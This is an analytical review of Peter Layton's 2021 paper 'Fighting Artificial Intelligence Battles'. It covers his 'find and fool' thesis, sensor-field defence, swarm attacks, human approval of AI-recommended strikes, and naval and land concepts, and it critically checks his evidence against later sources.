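# Peter Layton on Operational Concepts for AI-Enabled Warfare

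## Who Peter Layton is and what his 2021 paper set out to do

Peter Layton is an Australian defence analyst and a former Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) officer. In January 2021 the Australian Defence College published *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, his study of how armed forces might fight with and against artificial intelligence (AI). Most military AI plans at the time set out how a service would research, buy and introduce the technology. Layton asked how commanders would use it in battle, where they would position their ships, troops and aircraft, and how they would move them against an enemy that also had AI. He argues that AI will serve mainly to "find and fool", meaning to detect hidden targets and deceive the enemy's own detection.

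### Career and earlier work

Layton flew fast jets and maritime patrol aircraft, then worked on force development and major equipment projects and served as a defence attaché, according to AIIA Queensland's profile *Peter Layton (Dr)*. He reached the rank of group captain, equivalent to an army colonel. The US Secretary of Defense awarded him the Exceptional Public Service Medal for his work at the Pentagon on force structure, the mix of units and equipment that a military maintains. His doctorate, from the University of New South Wales, is on grand strategy, which is how a state plans to use all its means, military and other, to achieve its long-term ends. He has taught the subject at the US National Defense University. He is a visiting fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute in Queensland and an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank whose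 Trench Gascoigne Essay Prize he won in 2006, according to the Lowy Institute.

His thesis, *Improving Thinking About Grand Strategy*, gives policymakers a general diagnostic process and then applies it to historical cases. The 2021 paper is structured similarly, setting out a general scheme for defence and attack before applying it to sea, land and air. Layton has since continued to work on the subject, writing *Warfare in the Robotics Age* (2024) with Ash Rossiter of Khalifa University and giving a conference talk, *Heterogenous Air Power at War* (2026), about air forces that mix crewed aircraft with missiles and drones.

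Three papers Layton wrote for the RAAF's Air Power Development Centre led up to his 2021 study. In *Fifth generation air warfare* (2017), he described a force whose aircraft, ships and soldiers all share data over common networks. When he summarised that work for the military journal *Over the Horizon*, Layton (2017) conceded that he had mostly left out software. He turned to software in *Algorithmic Warfare* (2018), which covers machines that learn from data instead of following a programmer's fixed steps, as older ones do. He judged that these machines analyse large volumes of data better than people do but cope badly with small changes of context. In *Prototype Warfare, Innovation and the Fourth Industrial Age* (2018), which the RAAF released in February 2019, he turned to manufacturing and argued that once digital design and 3D printing make small batches affordable, a force can field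 a prototype, learn from it and soon replace it.

By 2021 these pieces fitted together. Networks would connect the force, learning software would interpret its sensor data, and rapid manufacturing would supply the many varied devices Layton expected an AI-enabled battlefield to need.

### Why technology needs a concept

An operational concept describes in general terms how commanders would arrange, move and use a force in battle. It lies between grand strategy and the single engagement. A well-known example is AirLand Battle, the US Army's 1980s scheme for fighting Soviet forces at the front and far behind it at the same time.

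When Layton wrote, spending on military AI and trials of it had advanced further than any operational concept for its use. The US Department of Defense had raised its AI investment from about $600 million in 2016–17 to $2.5 billion in 2021–22, across more than 600 projects. The US Navy's *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed ship, had sailed from California to Hawaii and back. In simulated close-in air combat, an AI-controlled F-16 had soundly beaten one flown by a very experienced pilot. But Layton noted that AI remained unproven in real combat operations.

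Layton did not think that buying AI would bring an advantage. Commercial firms develop most AI and sell it around the world, so planners should assume that the enemy's AI is at least as good as their own. Any advantage must then come from how people use it. Layton supports this with the work of the historians Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, who edited a 1998 study of military innovation between the two world wars. By his account, they found that armed forces brought new technologies into service successfully when they had sound concepts for using them. Military institutions must form a vision of future war, keep agonising over it even though it will almost certainly be vague, and connect it to operational realities. Layton had already argued in 2017 that leading-edge technology was not enough to prevail in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan.

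The history is a good reason to have a concept, but it helps much less in telling a sound concept from an unsound one. For that, Layton turns to tactics, the handling of forces in battle against an enemy who adapts. No strategy survives continual defeat in the field, although a country can win its battles and still lose the war, as the United States did in Vietnam. Layton cites the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that all strategic planning rests on tactical success. He therefore sets his concepts where the operational and tactical levels meet, low enough to deal with particular sensors, vehicles and weapons.

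### The basic terms

Layton confines himself to narrow AI, which matches or beats people at specific tasks in one domain but not across domains. General AI would equal the full range of human performance at any task. In 2021 he thought it was several decades away, citing a survey of experts. That forecast matters to his argument because the weaknesses he expects armies and navies to exploit are those of narrow systems.

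He also avoids defining AI by its likeness to human intelligence, which is how the Pentagon defined it in its 2018 strategy. He argues that such a definition can lead planners to consider only jobs that people already do. He prefers to think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which goes into most machines and is useful in combination with other things.

Layton divides narrow AI into two "waves". First-wave AI follows rules written by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used expert knowledge that programmers and grandmasters had put into its code. Such systems reason well about tightly defined problems, and an engineer can trace why one of them went wrong, but they handle uncertainty poorly and cannot learn. Second-wave AI is machine learning, in which an algorithm derives its own rules from examples. Given thousands of photographs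 labelled "transport aircraft", it learns to recognise the next one. Machine learning became practical once very large datasets and powerful graphics chips, originally developed for video games, were available. It is strong at perception and prediction, but Layton considered it weak at reasoning and unable to transfer what it had learned from one field to another. He also noted that even specialists often cannot explain how a deep neural network, its most capable form, reaches a result.

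Machine learning has not made first-wave software obsolete. Layton quotes Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, on the navy's autonomous ship. The nautical rules of the road are if-then rules, so first-wave software can apply them, but the ship needs machine learning in its camera to tell whether an approaching vessel is a container ship or a sailing boat. A third wave, able to adapt to context and converse in natural language, was a research goal of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in 2021, and Layton did not build on it.

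Edge computing means processing data on or near the sensor that collects it instead of sending it all to a distant data centre. Layton's civilian example is the Airbus A350, whose roughly 6,000 sensors produce 2.5 terabytes of data each day it operates. A small computer close to the sensors can assess the data as it arrives, forward the important part and delete the rest. He also describes a cheap drone that spots sharks near a beach without a wireless link to the cloud. Edge computing is useful to militaries because an enemy will try to jam radio links, and a device that can interpret its own data has less to transmit.

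Processing on board also lets a machine act without instructions. Layton uses three standard terms for the degree of human control. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take certain actions until a person approves them. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene; some missile defence systems already engage incoming missiles this way unless an operator overrules them. With a human out of the loop, no person guides the machine, approves its actions or is told about them. Designers who keep a human in the loop must decide which steps need approval, because a machine that needs permission at every step may be too slow to be useful. Layton's own concepts are for teams of people and machines in which human commanders approve attacks.

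### The enemy as a system

Layton expects armed forces to fit AI into their existing operational concepts at first. He argues that the concepts of Russia, China and the United States are more alike than different because all three draw on the work of Soviet military thinkers between the world wars.

The Soviet thinkers saw an enemy army as a deep system rather than a thin line of soldiers. Behind the front were second-echelon troops, reserves, artillery, transport, supplies and command posts, and fresh units kept moving forward, so attacking the front alone was inadequate. The aim was to paralyse the whole system through physical and mental shock until it could no longer perform the task its leaders had set. In Layton's account, a mobile group would drive far into the defence and cut the front off from its support. Simultaneous attacks on front and rear would force each enemy element to fight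 alone. Constant momentum would then keep the defenders from recovering their own tempo. These ideas were widely accepted by the end of the Cold War, and Layton sees them in both AirLand Battle and Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq.

Russian strategists have since extended the system's depth from the enemy's army to the whole state and its society. They strongly emphasize what they call the "initial period of war", by which they mean the time before combat starts. Cyber attacks and political and economic damage in this period are meant to bring the opponent close to defeat. They also write of "reflexive control", which means shaping an adversary's perceptions so that it voluntarily chooses what suits Russia.

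The Chinese military describes war as "systems confrontation", a contest between whole networks of forces, sensors, command and supply. The People's Liberation Army divides its own side into systems for command, reconnaissance and intelligence, firepower, information confrontation and support. It plans to win by using information dominance, precision strikes and joint operations to paralyse the opposing system's critical functions.

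American planners focus more narrowly on hostile military forces, but across land, sea, air, cyber and space together. They want any sensor to pass a target to any weapon. The older practice was to use a single kill chain within one domain. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to attacking it and checking the result. With several possible routes to the same target, losing one link no longer stops the attack.

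The main difference Layton finds is that China and the United States chiefly seek physical and technical damage, while Russia aims more at the opponent's mind, perhaps because its long-range strike forces are weaker. He drew the same contrast in 2017, when he noted that Russia preferred non-military to military means by four to one. The idea that the three countries' concepts share a lineage is his own interpretation, and he relies largely on Western research bodies such as RAND and MITRE for the Russian and Chinese parts.

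From this history Layton concludes that in the short to medium term AI will "enable the battlespace, not remake it". This is more cautious than the Royal Australian Air Force's 2018 abstract for his *Algorithmic Warfare*, which described AI as "irrevocably changing our operational art and the character of war". It is also easier to defend, since it requires only that AI improve jobs that forces already do. But it is slightly at odds with *AI-Enabled War-in-the-Air*, in which Layton introduced the 2021 paper to American air force readers. There he suggested that a considerable advantage may go to the first country that understands AI well enough to change a force structure centred on people. The two statements are compatible if the early steps are modest and the reorganisation comes later.

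### What the paper leaves out

Layton treats war at sea, on land and in the air separately because he thought a single concept for all three would have to be so abstract that its implications would be hard to grasp. As a result, his concepts are not "joint", the military word for operations in which several services fight together, although joint operations are central to the Chinese and American thinking he starts from. He discusses cyber and space only where they affect fighting in one of the other domains. He does not cover Russia's use of AI in influence campaigns or China's use of it to manage its own society.

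Layton gives logistics limited attention and sets aside education, training and administration. He also omits command and control, the arrangements through which commanders direct their forces. This omission is the hardest to accept because his concepts depend on an AI-enabled command system that gathers sensor data and turns a commander's orders into instructions for each robot. He describes what the system would do but not how an armed force would organise it.

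Layton presents the concepts as a basis for argument and says critics should take them apart and rebuild them. In the foreword, Group Captain Jerome Reid, director of Defence AI in Australia's Department of Defence, also called the paper a starting point for debate. The views in the paper are Layton's own and do not necessarily reflect those of the department or the Australian government.

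## Finding and fooling: how Layton expects AI to be used in battle

Armed forces collect far more video, radar data and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. Machine learning can search this material much faster than people can, and Layton judged in 2021 that it was also better at picking objects out of a cluttered background. He based his concepts on that ability and on how easily an enemy can deceive the technology.

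### Why hiding gets harder

Layton expects sensors to detect, locate and identify a force soon after it moves, and precision-guided weapons to hit it soon after that. He says two other advantages of AI also depend on finding the enemy. Commanders decide faster because they learn sooner where the enemy is. Software can forecast the enemy's moves well enough for a force to get into position to block them, but only if it has first located the enemy.

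A machine that can interpret its surroundings can also travel through them without a driver, so uncrewed vehicles appear throughout Layton's concepts, carrying sensors, jammers and supplies.

This is consistent with Layton's claim that AI will "enable" the battlespace in the short to medium term, "not remake it", because the claim is about operational concepts, which he expects to change little at first. Tactics could change a lot, since a commander who assumes the enemy can see everything has to disperse units and put much more effort into deception.

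### Why AI is easy to fool

A learning algorithm finds patterns in its training data that may not hold in the world. Layton says the most common cause of failure is training data that poorly represents the conditions in which the system is used. The training images may be sharper than those from a sensor in the field, or show whole objects where the sensor captures only part of one. This problem is worse in war because armies often fight in places for which they have few examples, and they may have no time to retrain a model on new data.

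Even a well-trained model loses accuracy as the world changes, a problem engineers call concept drift. A model that learned to recognize an enemy's vehicles from summer photographs may do worse once crews repaint them and cover them with netting. Letting the model keep learning in use is risky too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, where users taught it racist slang so quickly that the company shut it down after 16 hours. A model with fixed training data behaves more predictably but copes less well with change.

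An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Layton argues that fooling an algorithm takes considerably less effort than developing one, and points to clothes with outlandish patterns that confuse face recognition. Engineers can try to detect false inputs or make the training more robust, and he cites a study that favoured the second approach. However, he gives little evidence that deception takes less effort. A patterned shirt may defeat one camera, but a sensor network that combines images, heat, sound and radio signals is harder to fool. In his chapter on land war, he accepts that deception would have to convince several types of sensor, possibly until the end of the conflict, which could be expensive.

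If deception is still cheap enough to use widely, it becomes as important as detection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Battlespace*, a short RUSI commentary, Layton describes a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of surveillance systems and about as many jamming and deception systems. Each side sees thousands of plausible targets, few of them real. He calls this a "balance of confusion". He expects long quiet periods while each side works out what is real, then short exchanges of fire. He argues that some strategists' predictions of "hyperwar", fought at machine speed, assume near-perfect targeting.

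Layton thinks autonomous weapons may matter less than many fear, because enemy deception would force people to keep checking them. Unarmed autonomous machines may be more useful, since they can roam and collect data without raising the legal problems of lethal force or needing a constant link to an operator.

Layton insists on human–machine teams because of these same weaknesses. People generalise better from limited information and judge better when much is uncertain, while machines are faster and can handle far more data. His main illustration is Garry Kasparov's account of a chess tournament in which people working with computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Chess is a weak guide to war, though, because both players see every piece and none is a decoy. Layton himself warns that success in games transfers poorly to the real world, where inputs and interactions are less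 constrained.

### What general-purpose models have changed

Layton assumed that machine learning could not transfer knowledge between fields and that general AI was decades away. The first assumption no longer holds, because a single general-purpose model can now write software, interpret photographs, summarise reports and follow instructions in ordinary language. His estimate for general AI now looks too cautious, although current models still fail at some things that people find easy.

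Armed forces already use such models in operations. *The 90-Second War*, a 2026 essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes two cases. In January 2026 the United States ran Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, on classified networks during the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Its exact role remains classified. Weeks later US Central Command used AI models in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, to process sensor data, rank targets and run simulations. This use goes beyond the narrow recognition systems Layton had in mind.

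General-purpose models also outperform people at some visual judgements. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and leading models answered questions about the positions of objects in a scene after something had moved. When the answer depended on a distance threshold, people were right 71.3% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. People often answered as if nothing had moved. The two groups answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative, but it is a reason not to assume that people will catch a machine's mistakes.

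Other visual tasks remain harder for models than for people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions that people find easy, covering seven kinds of visual perception, from reading text in images to visual tracking. Its developers filtered out ambiguous questions so that wrong answers would reflect faulty perception rather than a misunderstood task. Models still showed consistent weaknesses.

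Small error rates matter on a battlefield because real targets are rare. Suppose a sensor field examines 10,000 objects, 100 of them enemy vehicles, and correctly classifies 97% of the vehicles and 97% of everything else. It flags 97 vehicles but also 297 harmless objects, so only about one alarm in four is real. Decoys would lower that proportion further.

These tests measure errors on ordinary images, not on decoys designed by an opponent who has studied the model. They support Layton's view that AI perception is brittle more directly than his view that it is cheap to fool. Hardware also limits how much the newer models can help, because the cheap sensors in his concepts have small, low-power chips that cannot run the largest models. General-purpose AI will therefore probably improve the command centre before it improves the sensors that send it data.

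### Defending with a sensor field

Layton first sets out a generic defence, whose main advantage is time to prepare. Before any fighting, the defender places many cheap sensors across the territory an attacker might cross, and also monitors the surrounding air, sea, space and computer networks. The sensors record what the area normally looks and sounds like, so that AI can recognise unusual movement sooner.

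Uncrewed vehicles add mobile sensors to the fixed ones. They look more closely at places that become important as the battle develops, and fill gaps when the enemy destroys some of the sensors. Each device processes its own data and sends on only what matters. A command system then combines the reports, filters out clutter and builds a single picture of the battle.

The system then combines this picture with models of the enemy's equipment and performance that analysts prepared in peacetime. It forecasts what the enemy may do, recommends how to use the defender's forces and estimates how effective they would be. After human commanders approve the targets, long-range guns, missiles or attack drones strike them, near the front or far behind it, provided the defender has good target data and weapons of suitable range. Layton thinks the defended territory could quickly become a "no-go zone".

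In a second group of uncrewed vehicles, some jam the enemy's sensors and others create false signals that show forces where there are none. A moving jammer is harder to hit than a fixed one. Because the defender can accept losing it, it can also go close to the approaching enemy, where jamming works best.

Commanders give a mission order rather than steering each of these machines. The command system turns the order into broad instructions for each vehicle, and the vehicles travel, interpret their sensors and coordinate with one another. This greatly reduces the radio traffic the force needs. It also makes the command system and its connections an obvious target, because sensors that cannot pass on what they detect contribute little to the common picture.

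### Attacking through a gap

The attacker also needs a defence to stop the enemy from advancing during the offensive, so Layton adds his generic offence to the generic defence. He thinks this is practical because automation would take over much of the defensive work and free people for the attack.

The defender has to cover a wide front, while the attacker chooses where and when to strike. The attacker masses large numbers of uncrewed vehicles at the chosen point and sends them into contact before any soldiers, accepting heavy losses of vehicles to wear down the defence. Once the vehicles have forced an opening, mobile forces of people and machines pass through it.

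Beyond the gap, the attackers are inside the defender's sensor field, where a large formation is easy to find and hit. Layton therefore proposes sending many small, fast units that spread out, share target locations, come together to attack and disperse again. Some concentrate on finding the enemy and others on deceiving it. A command centre in friendly territory gives them information about the wider battle.

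How these units coordinate affects whether they survive. In a centralised swarm, one computer directs every machine. This design is simple to build, but the swarm fails if the enemy destroys that computer. In a distributed swarm, the machines exchange messages with each other, and if one is destroyed, the swarm loses only that machine. Layton considers the distributed design more robust and easier to enlarge or divide, but it still depends on communication between units, which the defender will try to jam.

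Layton identifies two serious problems. The first is that each small unit has little or no armour, so a larger enemy force could trap and destroy it. The unit has to rely on movement, deception and the other units around it. The second is supply. Armies have usually used aircraft to support forces deep in hostile territory. Layton suggests that uncrewed vehicles could carry supplies to agreed meeting points, and that units could carry less if distant forces provided their surveillance and heavy fire. He has no firm answer for evacuating the wounded, although he thinks uncrewed vehicles may help.

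The offensive concept is the less convincing of the two. It requires the attacker to keep up a deception for a long time in places where the defender has had months to install sensors and record what is normal. If the deception fails, the defender can destroy the attacker's small units one by one.

### Prediction and data

Military writers often describe decisions with the observe–orient–decide–act (OODA) loop devised by the American airpower theorist John Boyd. A commander observes events, works out what they mean, chooses a response and carries it out. Layton calls this model retrospective, since nobody can observe an event until it has happened. He suggests AI could change the sequence to "sense–predict–agree–act". The machine senses the environment, predicts what the enemy might do and proposes a response. Once a person agrees, the machine sends instructions to the robots across the battlefield.

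The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because good commanders have always tried to anticipate and Layton returns to the OODA loop when he describes air defence. The larger change is in the human role. In Boyd's loop the commander interprets the situation and decides, whereas in Layton's a machine prepares an interpretation and a response for the commander to approve.

Prediction also gives the enemy something new to attack. A forecast is only as good as its model of the opponent, and an opponent who learns the model's assumptions can feed it misleading evidence. A feint by a few noisy decoys might produce a faulty prediction that sends a whole force to the wrong place.

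This is one reason Layton argues that data has replaced communication links as the critical asset. In the late 1990s, "network-centric" planners saw war as a contest between networks and concentrated on the links between their parts. An AI-enabled force also needs data to train its models, to establish what is normal in an area and to represent the enemy. Collecting, labelling and cleaning that data takes time and skilled people, and armed forces keep much of their data in separate offices that do not share it. A force that neglects this work in peacetime cannot easily make up for it in battle.

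The links that carry the data are still as important as before. Layton's defence needs a robust cloud, meaning shared computing and storage that units reach over a network, and he acknowledges that a military cloud must work under heavy electronic attack. Processing data on the sensor reduces the amount to send, but some must still be sent. A commander has to protect both the data and the links, because the enemy can corrupt the data or cut the links.

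### Human approval at machine speed

Layton's concepts assume that the person who approves an attack can make a real judgement. The records of two older weapons gave him reason to doubt this. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that ships use as a last defence against missiles. Patriot is a ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Both follow rules that programmers wrote and can operate with a human "on the loop", meaning able to intervene. By Layton's account, Phalanx had seen combat only once in that mode, and it fired at chaff, a decoy cloud of radar-reflecting material, instead of the incoming missile. Patriot had intercepted very fast ballistic missiles but had also shot down two friendly aircraft.

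Neither system uses machine learning, so we can learn little from these failures about that technology's particular weaknesses, but they show how hard it is to supervise a fast weapon. Layton warns that operators can develop a false sense of security and become passive monitors when failures are rare and unpredictable and there is a lot to watch. Yet he expects crews of ships under heavy missile attack to give up control altogether as the number of missiles rises.

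By 2026 the concern had extended from defensive guns to choosing targets. *The 90-Second War* argues that AI has shortened some decision loops to under 90 seconds, making a human in the loop a "bottleneck" and leaving commanders able only to supervise. The Cove reports about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of Epic Fury and calculates from this that humans had at most 48 seconds to review each target.

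According to an end note to the essay, the 90 seconds is a projection by analysts that neither the Pentagon nor Central Command has publicly confirmed. The 48 seconds comes from dividing 12 hours by 900, which assumes that one person reviewed every target in turn. Several teams working in parallel would have had longer, and planners may have examined some targets before the campaign began. The number of strikes shows that human review was under pressure, but not how long anyone spent on it.

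The campaign also does not refute Layton's forecast of slow, confused fighting, because he was describing two sides with comparable AI and plentiful means of deception. In Iran, American space and cyber forces acted first to disrupt and blind the air defences. Fast targeting is easier when the opponent can do little to confuse the attacker.

A follow-up essay in The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike on a target that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI states principles, but according to the essay, no published Australian doctrine sets the standard the commander must meet.

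More time would not solve everything, because a machine's recommendation influences the person who checks it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a 2025 policy brief, describes the ability to choose and act as distributed between people and machines. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* identifies the main risk as how people use such systems, including sometimes relying on them too much.

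Layton has moved in the same direction. In a 2025 RUSI commentary, which The Cove summarises, he argued that people and machines in a team share their thinking and that the machine's logic reshapes the human's. AI gives more weight to what can be counted, and it encourages automation bias, trusting a machine's output too readily, and action bias, preferring action to waiting. His example was Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, whose recommendations officers reportedly approved after 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes that reporting and describes Lavender as a database that helps human analysts. This argument about shared thinking weakens Layton's 2021 hope that human strengths would offset the machine's faults, because a person who has adopted the machine's assessment of a target is less likely to notice its errors.

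The follow-up essay proposes checks that units could try. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. Riskier strikes would need a second person's authorisation. A legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". This last check is the most useful against deception, because an enemy who has fooled the model has also fooled anyone who sees only its output, and more time to review that output would not help.

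## The concepts applied at sea, on land and in the air

Layton adapts his general scheme to each domain because ships, soldiers and aircraft differ in how well they can hide and how quickly a force can replace them. In all three domains, he works out the defence first and bases the attack on it.

### At sea

A surface warship has no cover at sea, and its electronics are so delicate that one small missile can put it out of action for the rest of a war without sinking it. Once it has fired its missiles, it generally has to return to a distant port to reload. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer who wrote a standard book on fleet tactics, therefore taught that a fleet should "attack effectively first", because the side that does so gains an advantage the other rarely overcomes. He considered fleet operations built on defence "conceptually deficient". He also ranked scouting above manoeuvre,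 since a fleet cannot strike an enemy it has not located.

Layton expects AI to complete a century of improvement in scouting by building a digital ocean, a near real-time computer model of a sea area based on data from many sensors. His main evidence that this is feasible is Ocean of Things, a DARPA programme to scatter thousands of small floats across the sea. Each float detects and identifies nearby ships, processes the data on board and periodically sends a summary by satellite to computers ashore. A float lasts about a year and costs about US$500 in lots of 50,000, or about $25 million per lot. Sea-going robots such as the Wave Glider would supply more data. The Wave Glider runs on wave and solar power for up to 12 months, and in 2015 it photographed vessels around the Pitcairn Islands for the British government. Layton thinks a whole ocean would still be difficult to model, but that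 current and near-term technology could cover enclosed waters such as the South China Sea.

Layton quotes William Williamson of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who expects navies to be able to track every combatant, with positions updated many times a day. An enemy could use those positions to decide where to search, but they would often be too old for aiming a weapon. A ship steaming at 25 knots can be 100 nautical miles away four hours after its last reported position. Williamson includes submarines in his forecast, but he mostly describes observing vessels in port and as they leave it. Layton calls submarines "remarkably hard to find".

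If captains must assume that the enemy knows where they are, Hughes's rule may have to become "defend effectively first", because the fleet has to survive long enough to reach a position from which it can fire. Layton writes in the 2021 paper that captains "will" make this assumption, but in his summary for naval readers he writes only that they "might".

Layton offers three layouts for the defence. Ships can cluster so that no single vessel faces a large missile attack alone, while uncrewed vessels nearby switch on their radars and the crewed ships use the reflected signals to aim. Ships can instead scatter and share radar data precise enough for one to fire at a target that only another has detected. Delays in passing the data limit how far apart they can be. Scattering is meant to make the ships hard to target, but Layton concedes that a digital ocean removes much of that advantage.

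The remaining layout, defence in depth, mainly protects against submarines. Fixed sensors and slow gliders towing sonar listen in the waters that submarines must cross. Closer to the fleet, uncrewed vessels send out sonar pulses and the warships listen for the echoes, which lets the warships detect a submarine without revealing themselves. *Sea Hunter*, the uncrewed ship that sailed to Hawaii and back, was originally designed to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines continuously.

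Decoys support all three layouts. When a warship leaves port, several uncrewed vessels could sail too, each transmitting a copy of the warship's electronic or acoustic signature, so that the enemy's digital ocean shows several identical warships. Other devices could fill the area with so much clutter that the enemy detects every vessel but cannot tell which are warships. Layton does not explain how a small vessel imitating a destroyer's signature would deceive a satellite camera. He suggests that once both sides use such methods, Hughes's rule may shorten to "attack effectively", because a fleet cannot quickly replace missiles wasted on decoys.

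Layton outlines several ways to attack, one of which uses three ships. A large, well-defended ship carrying most of the missiles stays far back. A smaller crewed warship moves into the area where the enemy probably is, and a stealthy uncrewed ship goes further still to collect target data. Jamming near the enemy fleet would probably break a direct link between the uncrewed ship and the large one, so the middle ship relays the data over two shorter distances. It also controls the uncrewed ship and carries a few missiles in case the link to the rear fails. The three ships need to share only the target's location, which is easier to send through interference than the constant, precise tracking data that scattered ships would have to share. Alternatively, one large crewed ship could direct a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles, which would supply most of its combat power.

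Layton extends the naval battlefield to the ports that supply a fleet, and argues that simultaneous attacks on ships and bases could leave the enemy no safe harbour. In *The Next Revolution in Military Affairs?*, a review of an American book on naval AI, Laird (2021) called Layton's conclusions "very helpful and balanced", but stressed that the likely opponents are nuclear powers. A navy must therefore consider how they would interpret an attack, as well as how fast it can deliver one. Layton's sea chapter does not discuss the danger of nuclear escalation, although missile strikes on a home port would sharply increase it.

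Layton notes that an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to resist a boarding party. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea just as a research ship was trying to retrieve it, and in 2018 Houthi forces captured a US Navy underwater vehicle off Yemen. Layton suggests fitting such craft with ordinary commercial equipment in peacetime, so that a captured one would reveal little. Maintenance is also a problem. Ship designers have always assumed that a crew will make repairs at sea, but the new vessels may have to run their engines for 90 days without anyone servicing them. Some engineers therefore propose designing them more like satellites, with backup systems that can reconfigure themselves after a failure.

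### On land

Layton describes land forces by their balance of protection, mobility and firepower. In positional warfare, a force moves to favourable ground, digs in and makes the enemy attack it. In manoeuvre warfare, it relies on speed and firepower and avoids the enemy's strong points. Interchangeability warfare, a term Layton takes from the American military writer Robert Leonhard, relies on protection and long-range firepower instead of movement. The force stays in a central position and hits the enemy from there, whether or not the enemy is advancing.

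He bases his land defence on this idea because he thinks firepower is becoming more important than movement, as the retired American general Glenn Otis predicted in 1995. His main example is a Russian rocket strike near Zelenopillya, in eastern Ukraine, on 11 July 2014. In Layton's account, Ukraine's 24th Mechanised Brigade was manoeuvring about 10 kilometres from the Russian border when small drones appeared overhead at around 4:20 am. About 40 salvos of rockets followed, and within five minutes they had destroyed the equipment of two understrength battalions, killed about 30 soldiers and injured several hundred.

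The Modern War Institute at West Point, however, reports that battalions from two brigades had assembled outside the town for a final push to the border. According to *A Russia revolution*, a British military briefing, the troops had set up a camp, and their radios were reportedly jammed minutes before the barrage. The Dupuy Institute's *The Russian Artillery Strike That Spooked The U.S. Army* (2017) explains that Western analysts took notice because the attackers had used drones to find targets in near-real time. None of these accounts mentions machine learning. A camp is also much easier to hit than a moving column, so the strike is better evidence of the danger of gathering in one place than of an army's ability to find moving forces.

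Layton's stronger evidence is the speed of the Russian kill chain. In Ukraine, Russian forces took 12–15 minutes from finding a target to destroying it. Russia then introduced networked sensors and command software that Layton compares to first-wave AI, and the time from detection to engagement in exercises reportedly fell to 3–4 minutes. The exercise figure comes from Grau and Bartles's *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*. The two figures measure slightly different intervals, and exercises are easier than war. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* found that some Russian targeting cycles took three minutes and others 30.

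The defender decides where to put the sensor field based on where the enemy stores its supplies. An army that relies on artillery must stockpile large amounts of ammunition behind the front, and the location of the depots shows where it intends to attack. Sensors in the ground detect vibration and sound, while drones and satellites observe from above. Software then matches each target to an available weapon. In a US Army live-fire trial in Germany, one program located targets in satellite data and another chose the weapons, which reduced a task that took minutes or hours to a few seconds.

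Layton draws three zones around the defending force. In the nearest, the zone of advantage, friendly firepower outweighs the enemy's and battlegroups can concentrate. In the contested zone, each side can hit the other, so both have to disperse. In the zone of vulnerability, furthest out, the enemy's fire is heavier and arrives faster. Only companies and smaller units are likely to survive in the two outer zones, and Layton expects AI to make those units far more capable.

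Layton reports that a platoon with drones and ground robots could control some 75 square kilometres instead of one. The estimate comes from a 2019 US Army simulation, described in Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019), in which a platoon of 40 soldiers repeatedly defeated a defending company of about 120 and lost only robots. The platoon's weapons and drones reached 5,000 metres instead of 500, and a circle with that larger radius covers about 78 square kilometres instead of 0.8. Ted Maciuba, a US Army official who worked on the experiment, later attributed the increase to "the magic of geometry" in *The 10x Tank Platoon*.

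The figure therefore shows how far the platoon could reach, and is weak evidence that AI can manage such an area. The AI that was supposed to combine the sensor data did not exist, so people outside the platoon interpreted the data and sent the commander text messages. The simulated defenders could not shoot down the drones, which Breaking Defense thought unlikely to be true of Russian forces. Maciuba (2025), in *The 10x Tank Platoon*, adds that the simulation took for granted the technology for launching and recovering swarms of armed drones. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School analysed the results and found that the platoon's effectiveness rose with the number of armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, but that the robots' 30 mm cannon made no difference. Layton's introduction cites the same wargame to claim that the US Army "has determined" that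 an AI-enabled force has about ten times the combat power of one without AI. That claim is too strong, because people did the AI's most important job in the simulation.

An army that fields more robots also needs more mechanics to maintain them. The three zones are in effect rings around a central supply hub that holds the ammunition, supports the troops and repairs the machines. If the enemy destroys the hub, many of the robots soon stop working. Layton would surround the hub with air defences, jammers, decoys and perhaps lasers, all of which need supplies too. He expects small units from both sides to mix fluidly across the zones while the campaign becomes static, because neither army can move far from its hub.

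An army still has to attack to win. Layton would send many small units past the enemy's hub to cut it off from fuel and ammunition, while ground robots stage diversions to hold the defenders in place. These units have to win what the US Marine Corps calls a "battle of signatures" by hiding or disguising the heat, noise and radio signals that give them away.

A serving Australian officer discussed this point in Grounded Curiosity's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles in the Land Domain*. He thought the attack resembled the combined-arms tactics Australian troops used on the Western Front in 1918. He noted that much of the technology was immature, but argued that the army could start preparing immediately at little cost. Recruits already learn why things are seen, and the same lessons could cover how sensors detect heat, sound and radio. This is probably the most useful advice to come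 out of the land chapter, because it holds even if the robots are delayed.

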